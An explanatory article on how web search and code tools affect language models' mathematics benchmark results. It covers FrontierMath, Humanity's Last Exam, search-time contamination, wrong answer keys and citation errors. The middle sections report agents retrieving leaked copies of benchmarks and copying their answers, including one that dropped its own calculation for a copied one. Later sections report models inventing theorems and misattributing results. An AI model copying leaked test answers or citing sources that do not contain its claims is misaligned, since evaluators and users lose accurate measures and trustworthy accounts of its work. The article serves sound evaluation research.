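Davis had heard indirectly from the mathematician Ken Ono that turning on web search made ChatGPT much better at mathematics. The scores are consistent with this, but they don't show that retrieved pages caused the improvement. The model may have searched without citing anything, or turning on search may have changed something else, such as the model's instructions. The improvement could also be due to chance.

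### Four changes against one

Davis roughly estimated how likely such a result would be by chance. Counting each part of problems 10 and 20 separately gives 24 items. Suppose both versions of o4-mini answer every item correctly with the same probability q, and all the answers are independent. Davis calculated that the chance of one version beating the other by four, while missing only one item that the other solved, is highest at q = 0.85, where it is about 0.05.

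However, the version with search led by only three items on this count, with 20 correct answers to 17. Davis's figure matches the probability of a lead of at least four with at most one loss. For a lead of at least three, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 0.09. This counts only leads by the version with search, and including equally large leads by the other version doubles that maximum to about 0.19.

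The assumption that every item is equally hard is also unrealistic, and Davis called the method "really not a kosher way to do statistics". A sign test avoids this assumption by ignoring the items on which both versions did equally well. If search makes no difference, each of the five changes is equally likely to go either way. Of the 32 possible sequences, 12 have at least four changes in the same direction (two with all five and ten with exactly four). The two-sided p-value is therefore 12/32 = 0.375, so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time.

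With only five changes, no result could have met the usual significance threshold of 0.05, since even five improvements and no losses would give p = 2/32 = 0.0625. A test three times as long with the same pattern, 12 improvements and three losses, would give about 0.035. Davis's result is therefore compatible with a large benefit from search, but it is weak evidence for one and gives almost no information about how often search does harm.

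### FrontierMath in 2025

FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, is much larger and harder. Mathematicians wrote its problems, most of which are private, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours or more. In 2025, the main set (Tiers 1–3) had 290 private problems, and the harder Tier 4 had 48.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) pooled 127 runs of various models on Tiers 1–3. Together, the models solved 165 of the 290 problems at least once. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system, was the only one that could search the web, and it solved 14 problems that no other model did. Only 11 other problems were solved by just one group of runs, across all the other models.

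Epoch AI thought search was the likely explanation. None of the problems can be solved just by looking up the answer, but some require adapting an obscure result, which search could help find.

ChatGPT Agent solved 142 problems across its 16 runs, and other models solved 23 that it never did. Compared with GPT-5 alone, which had 32 runs, ChatGPT Agent solved 18 problems that GPT-5 missed, and GPT-5 solved 10 that ChatGPT Agent missed. These differences can't be attributed to search, because the two systems were different and had different numbers of runs. On a single run, ChatGPT Agent solved slightly fewer problems than GPT-5 on average, 80 compared with 85. It solved more only over many runs, with a total of 142 to GPT-5's 130 after 16 runs each.

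The repeated GPT-5 runs also show how much answers change when the setup stays the same. One run solved 85 problems on average, and two runs together solved 101, so on average each run solved about 16 that the other missed. If someone ran GPT-5 once without search and once with it, we should therefore expect about 16 answers to change from right to wrong even if search had no effect.

Epoch AI also ran a trial on Tier 4 in 2025 with GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy. At first, none of these models was available through its usual programming interface, so the researchers entered the problems into the ordinary web apps, where the models could search and run code. *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that this was a valid test because the problems are not public and the rules allow a solver to look up mathematical papers.

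When GPT-5 Pro became available through the interface, Epoch AI tested it again in its usual setup. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, this setup lets a model run Python but gives it no web search. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems both times, but not all the same six. The two runs together solved eight, so they had four in common and each solved two that the other missed:

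| | Solved in the usual setup | Missed in the usual setup |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in the web app | 4 | 2 |
| Missed in the web app | 2 | 40 |

In the web app, GPT-5 Pro solved two problems it had missed in the usual setup and missed two it had solved there, so its total score stayed the same. From the scores alone, we might have concluded that search made no difference to any answer.

Search may still not have caused any of the four changes. The two setups also had different prompts and interfaces. Two of the 48 results changed in each direction, or about 4%, slightly less than the 5–6% that GPT-5 showed between identical runs on the easier tiers. The scores are also slightly uncertain. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grading software had been rejecting correct answers to one Tier 4 problem and listed GPT-5 Pro among the models that had solved it.

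### FrontierMath in 2026

The clearest suggestion that a source can help with one of these problems came from GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. It solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model seemed to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author didn't know about the preprint.

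Epoch AI's usual setup doesn't include search, so the model may have remembered the preprint from training. If it found the preprint through a search instead, this would be a good example of a wrong-to-right change. The example also shows how hard it is for a problem's author to rule out shortcuts in the literature.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because Epoch AI released a revised benchmark on June 12, 2026, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, including two public ones, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Some of the problems that models missed in 2025 may therefore have been faulty.

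Models have also solved nearly all of the harder tier. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, which is what 40 correct answers out of the 41 private problems would give. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reported that the model solved the last Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved. For Epoch AI's newer, harder benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%).

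A benchmark on which a model already scores 98%, or 40 of 41 problems, could be a very good test of whether search causes wrong answers, though it can't show much benefit from search. If the model got several of those 40 problems wrong in repeated runs with search, the errors would be hard to attribute to chance, and its reasoning would show whether a retrieved source was responsible. Neither Epoch AI nor OpenAI seems to have published such a test.

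### Search and code together

Most comparisons from 2026 enable search and code at the same time. The best-known use the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, only some of which are mathematical. The figures below come from a table published by R&D World (2026) and from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The last column divides the gain by the share of questions the model missed without tools.

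| Model | No tools | With tools | Gain in points | Gain as a share of missed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.3% | 64.7% | 8.4 | 19% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.5% | 63.9% | 7.4 | 17% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |

Stronger models tended to gain fewer points, but they also had fewer wrong answers to correct. For every model except Mythos 5, the net gain was 16–19% of the questions it had missed. So there is little sign here that tools become less useful as models improve, at least on questions the models still get wrong.

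As with the gpt-oss models, we can't separate the effects of search and code, or tell how large either was on the mathematics questions. The scores also don't rule out that tools caused many wrong answers. Claude Opus 5 missed 35.3% of the questions with tools, and in principle it could have answered any of those correctly without them.

Anthropic's precautions against leaked answers also make right-to-wrong changes harder to count. The company blocked websites known to discuss the exam, used another model to look for leaked answers in the transcripts, and marked the confirmed cases as wrong. The rule is reasonable, but Opus 5 might have solved some of those questions without the leak. Those would count as right-to-wrong changes, even though the model never answered them incorrectly.

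Anthropic also published a purely mathematical comparison, using the ArXivMath benchmark from MathArena, a project that tests models on recent mathematical problems. The benchmark's problems come from the abstracts of new research papers, and each has a definite final answer. On the 49 problems released in June 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8% without tools and 91.3% with them.

Anthropic ran each problem four times, making 196 attempts in each condition, so the scores correspond to 178 correct attempts without tools and 179 with them. Chance could easily explain a difference of one. But the totals could be this close even if tools changed many individual results. If we paired the attempts, tools could have corrected all 18 failures and spoiled 17 successes.

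Anthropic doesn't specify which tools Opus 5 had on ArXivMath. Search would have let it cheat, since the abstract behind each problem is online and may contain the answer. Opus 5 got only one more attempt right with tools, which suggests that the tools didn't include search, that Anthropic blocked the relevant pages, or that Opus 5 rarely looked for them. The comparison is weak evidence about whether search would help on harder problems, because Opus 5 failed so few attempts without tools.

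*Riemann-Bench* (Garre, Knutsen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with access to search and Python on 25 research-level problems, running each problem 100 times. The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved only 6% on average. The study included no runs without tools, so we can't tell whether search raised or lowered these scores.

A model with access to search may still make up a source. In one failure, such a model was asked to count certain algebraic structures and based its answer on a classification theorem that doesn't exist, inventing an author and theorem number for it. The answer, 2²⁹⁹, was wrong by orders of magnitude. A search for the theorem would probably have found nothing, which could have warned the model.

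### Search on its own

To isolate the effect of search, researchers have to keep every other tool the same. The early tests of Search-o1 did this for mathematics, since QwQ-32B-Preview could not run code with or without search. With Search-o1, the model solved 16 more MATH500 problems overall but missed 68, so anywhere from 0 to 68 answers could have changed from right to wrong. When the distilled DeepSeek-R1 model searched without condensing the results, it solved one fewer AIME problem, so at least one answer must have changed from right to wrong, though possibly by chance.

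No published result from 2026 seems to test a current model on the same mathematical problems with and without search while keeping everything else the same. The closest substitute is an informal test on science questions, rivus' *GPQA Diamond* (2026), which gave models the same 100 questions with and without their built-in web search. With search, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 93% to 90% and GPT-5.2's from 75% to 68%, while mid-tier models gained about two points. Gemini 3 Pro also took 563 seconds with search, compared with 216 without it.

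Like DeepSeek-R1's losses on SealQA, these results are consistent with models following sources too readily, but the test is too small to rely on. GPT-5.2 had a net fall of seven correct answers, so at least seven must have changed from right to wrong. If exactly seven did and none changed from wrong to right, a sign test would give a p-value of about 0.016, fairly strong evidence of harm. If 12 changed from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, the p-value would be about 0.14.

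Results for separate subjects can reveal some of the harm that an average hides. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found that search reduced the average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. But search raised the rate from 25.7% to 29.0% for Opus on coding and from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2 on legal questions.

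## When a search finds the answer to the test

A search during a test can return the test question together with its answer. Researchers usually publish their benchmarks, and people repost the questions in datasets, papers, forums and blogs. If a model searches for a problem's wording, a copy is likely to rank highly because few other pages match the query as closely. The model can then answer correctly without solving the problem.

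This search-time contamination makes search look more useful than it is. If the model would otherwise have missed the problem, a copied answer counts as a wrong-to-right change, just like an answer it worked out using a relevant theorem, though only the theorem could help with a new problem. Some of the gains from tools on public tests such as Humanity's Last Exam may therefore come from copying answers.

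### Scale AI's study

In August 2025, researchers at the AI company Scale AI published the first measurements of this effect. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, the science questions in GPQA, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They checked whether the agents had retrieved copies of the benchmarks from Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets. These are the shares of questions for which they had:

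| Agent | Humanity's Last Exam | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.36% | 1.20% | 2.34% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.44% | 1.11% | 1.90% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.36% | 0.99% | 4.15% |

The creators of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA had restricted access to the official copies, but other users had uploaded unrestricted ones.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro was over 10 percentage points more accurate on questions for which it found a copy than on the others, and Sonar Deep Research was over 20 points more accurate. Those questions could have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the same ones again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If this means percentage points, Sonar Pro lost about 13 of its 84 affected questions, or half a point of its overall score.

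The agents' logs show how the copies changed their answers. In one case, Sonar Deep Research worked out an answer, found a different one in an unofficial copy of the exam, and gave the copy's answer. This improved its score because its own answer was wrong. But the agent dropped its calculation because of a label on a dataset, and it could have dropped a correct one for the same reason.

The 3% figure is probably too low an estimate of total contamination, because the check covered only Hugging Face addresses that contained a benchmark's name. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell when searches were limited to pages from before each benchmark's release. The excluded pages may have contained other copies of the questions, but also legitimate new information, so contamination may not explain the whole drop.

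The rate also depends on the search tool. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved pages from Hugging Face. The study gives no separate results for mathematics.

### Three levels of leakage

Retrieving a page about a benchmark doesn't always reveal an answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore distinguished three levels of leakage:

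- **Metadata:** the search results include an address that points to a benchmark or a site with exam questions.
- **Context:** a page the agent opens contains the question's wording or source passage, but not the answer.
- **Explicit answer:** a page the agent opens contains both the question and its answer.

They ran an openly available agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on 6,803 questions, nearly all of them medical. Their counts give these shares of questions with each kind of leakage, and one question can have several:

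| Benchmark | Questions | Metadata | Context | Explicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5% | 14.3% | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 29.8% | 2.9% | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 48.3% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6% | Under 0.1% | 0.9% |

Only explicit answers consistently helped. On MedMCQA, the agent's provisional answer was right 19.3% of the time when it opened a page containing the answer, and 79.5% of the time one turn later. Accuracy rose from 14.2% to 25.7% after context leakage and fell from 27.7% to 16.6% after metadata leakage. These figures are somewhat low because turns without a provisional answer counted as wrong.

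Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on those without leakage (20.8%). But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149, which could have added at most two points. The rest of the gap may simply be due to the questions without leakage being harder.

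MedMCQA had far more leaked answers, but they explain only part of the benefit of search. The agent scored 72.5% without search and 87.3% with it, including about 85% on the questions without an explicit leak. If questions with and without leaks were equally hard, the leaked answers account for two or three points of the gain.

The effect on scores can be small even when leakage is very common. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

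Another agent, Valyu, had no leaks on the same 100 questions, probably because it searches curated sources. But its leakage rate was 65% or 78% (the paper gives both figures) on PubMedQA, whose questions come from medical abstracts that Valyu can search. ArXivMath has the same weakness because it is based on abstracts of mathematics papers.

### Write-ups of mathematical problems

Epoch AI encountered this problem in mathematics when xAI commissioned it to evaluate Grok 4. According to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, the more powerful version, Grok 4 Heavy, was available only through a website, where it searched very readily. It often found write-ups of problems that Epoch AI wanted it to solve by itself.

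Grok 4 Heavy searched the web even for simple word problems. One was to find how many trucks, each able to carry 2,000 pounds, are needed to move 80 flagstones of 75 pounds each in one trip. The answer is four, because each truck can carry only 26 whole stones and three trucks can carry only 78. Dividing the total weight of 6,000 pounds by 2,000 gives three, which is wrong. The evaluator had already discussed this problem on a blog, so when Grok 4 Heavy answered correctly after searching, the answer alone couldn't show whether it had worked out the catch itself or read about it.

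Epoch AI therefore relied mostly on the standard Grok 4, which it could run without search through xAI's API. That model solved the flagstone problem in all ten attempts, so Grok 4 Heavy probably didn't need the web either.

Models don't necessarily score higher on problems that have solutions online. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of university-level proofs, compared 88 problems that had solutions online with 126 that didn't. Across five models, the pass rate was only 1.1 percentage points higher on the first group, and the difference in scores was not statistically significant. This is only indirect evidence about search-time contamination, because it compared different problems rather than the same problems with and without search.

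### When the published answer is wrong

Most benchmarks grade a model by comparing its answer with an answer key. If the key is wrong, a model that derives the true answer is marked wrong. Copies of the benchmark online usually repeat the key's mistake, so a model can be marked correct for copying the wrong answer from one of them.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) gives an example of an error in the answer key for SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems. Jake brings 6 balloons to the park and buys 3 more there, and the question is how many he brought. The correct answer is 6, but the key lists 9.

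Much harder tests also have wrong answer keys. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, accepting 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 unresolved. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores. The reviewers judged the answers invalid for 36.8% of the mathematics questions that failed the first check, so the share among all the mathematics questions must be lower.

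One of the wrong answer keys was for a question about speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model. A draft model proposes each token, and the main model accepts it with probability min(1, p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the main model and the draft model, respectively, give the token. The question was what the expected acceptance rate is when both are the same model. Then p = q, so the rate is exactly 1. The original key was "less than 1" because its author had confused the algorithm with small rounding differences in the hardware.

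GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on the text questions whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues revised, and from 33.4% to 43.3% on the full set of text questions. The reviewers had used models' answers as one source of evidence, which may have favoured corrections that models agreed with, but the gap is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

Estimates of error rates vary widely:

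- *ASyMOB* (2025) puts labelling and formatting errors in existing mathematical benchmarks at up to 5–10%.
- Epoch AI originally estimated that about 1 in 20 FrontierMath problems had errors. In May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, a review with AI assistance flagged fatal errors in about a third. The share corrected or removed in the June revision was even higher, at 42%.
- EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a comparison of 12 models' answers to 5,406 questions from many subjects. The 63 wrong keys are about 1.2% of those questions.

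A wrong answer can also spread to new tests. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found wrong answers in a multiple-choice benchmark that were carried over from GSM8K, the older set of school problems on which the benchmark was based. A model that found both versions might count them as two independent sources for the same answer.

### How wrong keys distort the effect of search

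Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems and 10 of its keys are wrong. Without search, a model derives the true answer to 80% of the problems, whether or not the key is right. With search, it finds the published answer to half of them and always copies it. Suppose also that its own mistakes never happen to match a wrong key. The table compares how many answers are really correct with how many get the mark:

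| Problems | Number | Correct without search | Marks without search | Correct with search | Marks with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published answer found, key right | 45 | 36 | 36 | 45 | 45 |
| Published answer found, key wrong | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Not found, key right | 45 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Not found, key wrong | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 72 | 85 | 86 |

Search corrects nine answers and spoils four, for a net gain of five. The benchmark counts the four spoiled answers as corrected, and an experimenter would see 14 improvements and no harm. The net gain comes entirely from copying and would disappear on new problems.

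The example uses a high leakage rate to make the effect easy to see. If the model found published answers to only 3.4% of the problems, as Sonar Pro did on Humanity's Last Exam, the apparent gain would be about one point and the real gain about a third of a point.

### Blocking, private problems and published logs

Blocking websites removes the easiest copies to find. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) blocked known benchmark pages and filtered out searches that named a benchmark. Before this, five open search agents had tried to reach such material in 2.1% to 11.2% of their attempts at BrowseComp, a set of factual questions that require long searches. Agents-A1 was affected most. Its score fell from 91.6% to 46.5% on the questions where it had tried this, and from 63.4% to 58.3% overall. The other four lost between 0.1 and 2.7 points.

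Rerunning the affected questions is better than marking them all wrong. When Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had used leaked material on 11 BrowseComp questions, it blocked the sources and reran those questions. The model still got eight right, so marking all 11 wrong would have understated its score.

No list of blocked sites can be complete, and a broad list also blocks useful pages. GitHub, for example, hosts copies of benchmarks but also a lot of mathematical software. Some benchmarks contain a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers recognise and exclude copies. Han and colleagues found, however, that people who reposted the questions had sometimes removed it.

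Blocking also can't remove what a model has memorised. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp questions without retrieving anything, although some of this may be general knowledge. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports direct evidence of memorised tests. Some base models (models before their final stages of training) could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt.

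Keeping problems private prevents a search from finding the official answer, provided nobody leaks it. But a model can still find a paper that makes the problem much easier, and outsiders have a harder time noticing errors in the benchmark. FrontierMath's revision, for example, came well after companies had started using its scores to compare models.

Using new problems is another option. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) explains that MathArena regularly takes questions from recent papers and retires older sets. This leaves less time for copies to spread, but a search can still find the papers themselves. Adamczewski and Bloom avoid an answer key by choosing open problems and having Lean check the proofs. They note that it can still be hard to judge how much of a solution already existed in the literature.

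Published logs let other researchers check whether a model copied an answer, and whether it had derived a different one first. Many commercial agents provide only a summary and a list of pages, which isn't enough to tell. But full logs can contain the questions and answers, so a later search might find the logs. Developers could reduce this risk by giving auditors private access while a benchmark is in use and publishing the logs once they retire it.

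## How errors with search differ from errors without tools

Without tools, reasoning models tend to misremember formulas, invent references and rely on patterns they haven't proved. Models trained to search invent fewer papers, but they still cite real papers for results those papers don't contain. Running code prevents some arithmetic mistakes, but a model may then test a claim on a few numbers when the problem calls for a proof.

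Much of the evidence comes from mathematicians who read a few solutions closely. Their reports describe errors well but give little information about how common each kind is.

### Mistakes made from memory

The most detailed account of errors without tools is a 2025 Epoch AI review, for which fourteen mathematicians read 29 complete chains of thought from o3-mini-high on FrontierMath problems. They found hallucinations in about 75% of the chains. Thirteen of the 29 ended in the right answer.

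The model was usually good at recalling which mathematics was relevant. The reviewers gave it at least three out of five for this on about two-thirds of the chains. It was worse at the details, and sometimes wrote "(…)" in place of part of a formula.

These hallucinations often did not lead to a wrong answer. About 22 of the 29 chains contained one, but only 16 chains ended in a wrong answer, so at least about six of the 13 correct answers came from chains with a hallucination.

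The model also tried to fetch information from many web addresses it had made up. OpenAI ran the test with its own software, and Epoch AI didn't know which tools this provided, so o3-mini-high may have had some help. But its errors are what we would expect from a model that relies on memory.

Another common fault was guessing without proof. One reviewer described how the model found a correct conjecture and used it to get the right answer without trying to prove it. FrontierMath checks only final answers, so this earned full marks. After searching, QwQ-32B-Preview took the same shortcut on the tangent problem by extrapolating from three cases, so search doesn't necessarily prevent it.

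Some failures involved no false statement. On a problem about partitions, which are ways of writing a whole number as a sum, o3-mini-high could produce the results it needed but didn't add them up. About three of its 16 wrong answers were this close to a correct solution.

### Real papers quoted wrongly

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe how search changed the errors of Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research system. Without tools, the underlying model often made up citations and, less often, miscalculated. After extensive training in tool use, Google Search and web browsing substantially reduced the number of citations with fictitious titles or authors, though internet access alone didn't solve the problem. The remaining errors were subtler, such as citing a real paper for a result it doesn't contain.

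The paper reports no error rates, so we can't tell how large the reduction was or how many subtle errors remained. We also can't credit the improvement to search alone, because the model had received extra training.

In one example, a model without search was asked whether the pretzel knot P(−3, 5, 13) has infinite order in the smooth concordance group. Infinite order means that joining any number of copies of the knot never produces a knot that bounds a smooth disc in four-dimensional space. The model cited Theorem 3.1 of a paper that does not exist, which it attributed to Livingston and Naik with a journal, volume and page numbers.

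The other example comes from a model trained to use tools. For a question about the divisors of typical whole numbers, it cited a 1976 paper by Galambos for a "classical result". The claimed result was that, for almost all whole numbers, if the prime factors are listed in increasing order, each one after a fixed position is larger than the product of all the smaller ones. The number 1806 = 2 × 3 × 7 × 43 has this property from the start, because 3 > 2, 7 > 6 and 43 > 42. The number 210 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 doesn't, because 5 < 6. The paper exists, but it doesn't contain this result.

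The supposed result is also false, which we can show without opening the paper. If it were true, the largest prime factor of almost every number would exceed the product of its other prime factors, and so would exceed roughly the square root of the number. (Repeated prime factors make little difference.) But only about 69% of whole numbers have a prime factor larger than their square root, so the claim fails for at least about 31% of numbers. A single exception, such as 210, wouldn't disprove the claim, because it is only about almost all numbers.

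Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports similar errors in a model that had both search and code. Google commissioned the study, but Epoch AI kept editorial control. The mathematician Paata Ivanisvili tried Deep Think on eight problems from his own research. In six, it cited work that didn't exist or didn't contain the results Deep Think attributed to it. GPT-5 Pro's references on the same problems were substantially better. Another mathematician, Dan Romik, gave Deep Think different tasks and found its references accurate in two cases, so the error rate probably depends a lot on the question as well as the model.

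A wrong citation doesn't always affect the answer. On a problem about a method of sorting lists, Deep Think used the correct formula, from a 2020 paper by Defant, but credited it to a 2000 paper by Bousquet-Mélou, which doesn't contain it. When asked about the source, the model named the right paper but gave the wrong journal and two broken links. In other attempts it tried to derive the formula, and succeeded only when it calculated small cases and guessed the pattern, much as o3-mini-high had done.

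Deep Think also made the mistakes of an unaided model when it apparently didn't search. Epoch AI gave it a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad about functions f that turn fractions into fractions. For every x and y, at least one of these equations must hold:

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y

f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)

The task is to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for any one function. The answer is 2, but Deep Think answered 1 in nine of ten attempts, based on the false claim that the sum is always 0.

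A counterexample is f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. The first equation holds when the fractional part of x is at least as large as that of y, and the second holds when it is no larger. For r = 0 the sum is 0. For r = ½ it is −½ − 1½ = −2, so the sum takes two values.

Deep Think often made up citations to support false claims about these functions. The problem's author invented the word "aquaesulian" for them, so a search for the word would surely have found the problem. Epoch AI concluded that the model hadn't searched, at least in the attempt where it treated the word as an established term. Some or all of the model's bad citations to Ivanisvili may also have come from memory rather than from pages it had found.

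When Romik asked Deep Think to find mistakes in his graduate textbook, it reported many that weren't there, apparently because the text had been extracted incorrectly from the PDF. It did find a real logical error and some inconsistent notation. Romik supplied the book himself, but a model could misread a PDF it found through search in the same way.

### Misused papers in the First Proof trials

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four systems on ten problems. At least two expert referees read each of the 39 solutions, and the editors then marked it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected.

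Seventeen solutions received one of the top two grades. Of the 22 that failed, nine misused the literature at an important step, going by the editors' summaries. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced five of these nine, and they were its only failures. The other four came from academic teams' systems: two from Princeton's Momus, one from UCLA's system and one from ProofCouncil, whose team is based mainly at ETH Zurich.

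In the clearest case, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro assumed what it had to prove. The mathematician Larry Guth had asked it to prove an inequality about maps between four-dimensional boxes. The model quoted a theorem that was essentially the same as the problem, attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth that contains no such theorem, and derived the answer in a trivial step.

In another solution, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a real theorem but left out a qualifier. The problem was whether a certain randomly changing system can have more than one stable long-run distribution. The proof needed a property to hold from every starting state, but the theorem guarantees it only from *almost* every state, which allows exceptions with probability zero. For example, a number chosen at random between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being exactly ½, but ½ is still a possible choice. The model had identified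 this property as the key point of the proof. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate.

Two systems made almost the same mistake on a problem about weighted averages. Each of several random outcomes is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the weights add up to 1. The task is to find every p for which the weighted average is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. This condition fails at p = 0.4, for example. With three equal weights, the average reaches 0.4 only if at least two outcomes are 1, which has probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, below the required 0.4.

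ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA system each based their proof on two lemmas that don't seem to appear in the papers they cited. The referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA system's lemmas. Even a slightly weaker version of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would imply a form of a conjecture that is still open.

Published results on the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which is about sums of real numbers, prove the inequality for all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. Both systems missed this connection, and so did ProofCouncil, although it had derived a condition that becomes a case of the conjecture after a simple rescaling. Searching for the conjecture by name would have been easy, but the problem doesn't mention it.

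The remaining cases include a definition that Momus made up and attributed to a paper written before anyone had defined the concept in that setting. ProofCouncil cited two papers for a claim, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

These errors resemble Aletheia's and Deep Think's, but we can't attribute them to search. The test allowed limited downloading of papers, but Abouzaid and colleagues don't specify whether ChatGPT 5.5 Pro could search the web. The errors may have come from imperfect recall of the papers from its training data.

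The next batch, in October 2026, provides clearer evidence about models with search. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), three of the five systems had web search on, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a new version of ProofCouncil. First Proof (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems and ProofCouncil nine.

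GPT-6 Astra's and ProofCouncil's citations were less reliable than their mathematics. Referees considered the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. So at least three of GPT-6 Astra's correct solutions and at least two of ProofCouncil's had inadequate citations.

Some of these may have misquoted nothing but still failed to credit earlier work. In the June batch, for instance, two of the three accepted solutions to a problem about Möbius bands closely followed a published proof without citing it. The October results also can't show what search changed, because they include no matching runs without it. Comparing the two batches wouldn't help much either, because both the problems and the scoring rules had changed, as Jiang and colleagues point out.

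### What happens when models can run code

Research on code provides a more direct comparison. For *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) collected 1,679 competition problems for which a language model judged Python to be helpful but not sufficient. They tested seven models on 1,000 of these, with and without the option to run Python, and kept the rest for training.

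The study looked for "tool-induced myopia", in which a model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39. A model that tested these 40 values with code might conclude that the expression is always prime, but at n = 40 it equals 41². The mistake would be in generalizing from the tested values, since the code itself would have worked correctly.

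To judge the reasoning separately from the final answer, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used only solutions that reached the correct answer. GPT-5 compared each model's solutions with and without code and chose the one with deeper reasoning and fewer errors. It also counted how many steps of a reference solution were missing. A smaller model trained to detect mistakes scored the individual steps.

For problems that a model solved both ways, GPT-5 also rated four types of error: faulty logic, unsupported assumptions, invalid strategies, and mistakes in algebra or arithmetic. The last two columns of this table show how the rates of two of these types changed when code was available:

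| Model | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code | Solution with code preferred | Logic errors | Algebra and arithmetic errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 41.4% | +3.0 | +2.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 45.6% | +5.0 | −5.3 |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 50.9% | +6.1 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 44.0% | +4.6 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 47.3% | +1.2 | −3.3 |
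| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.4% | +0.1 | +0.4 |
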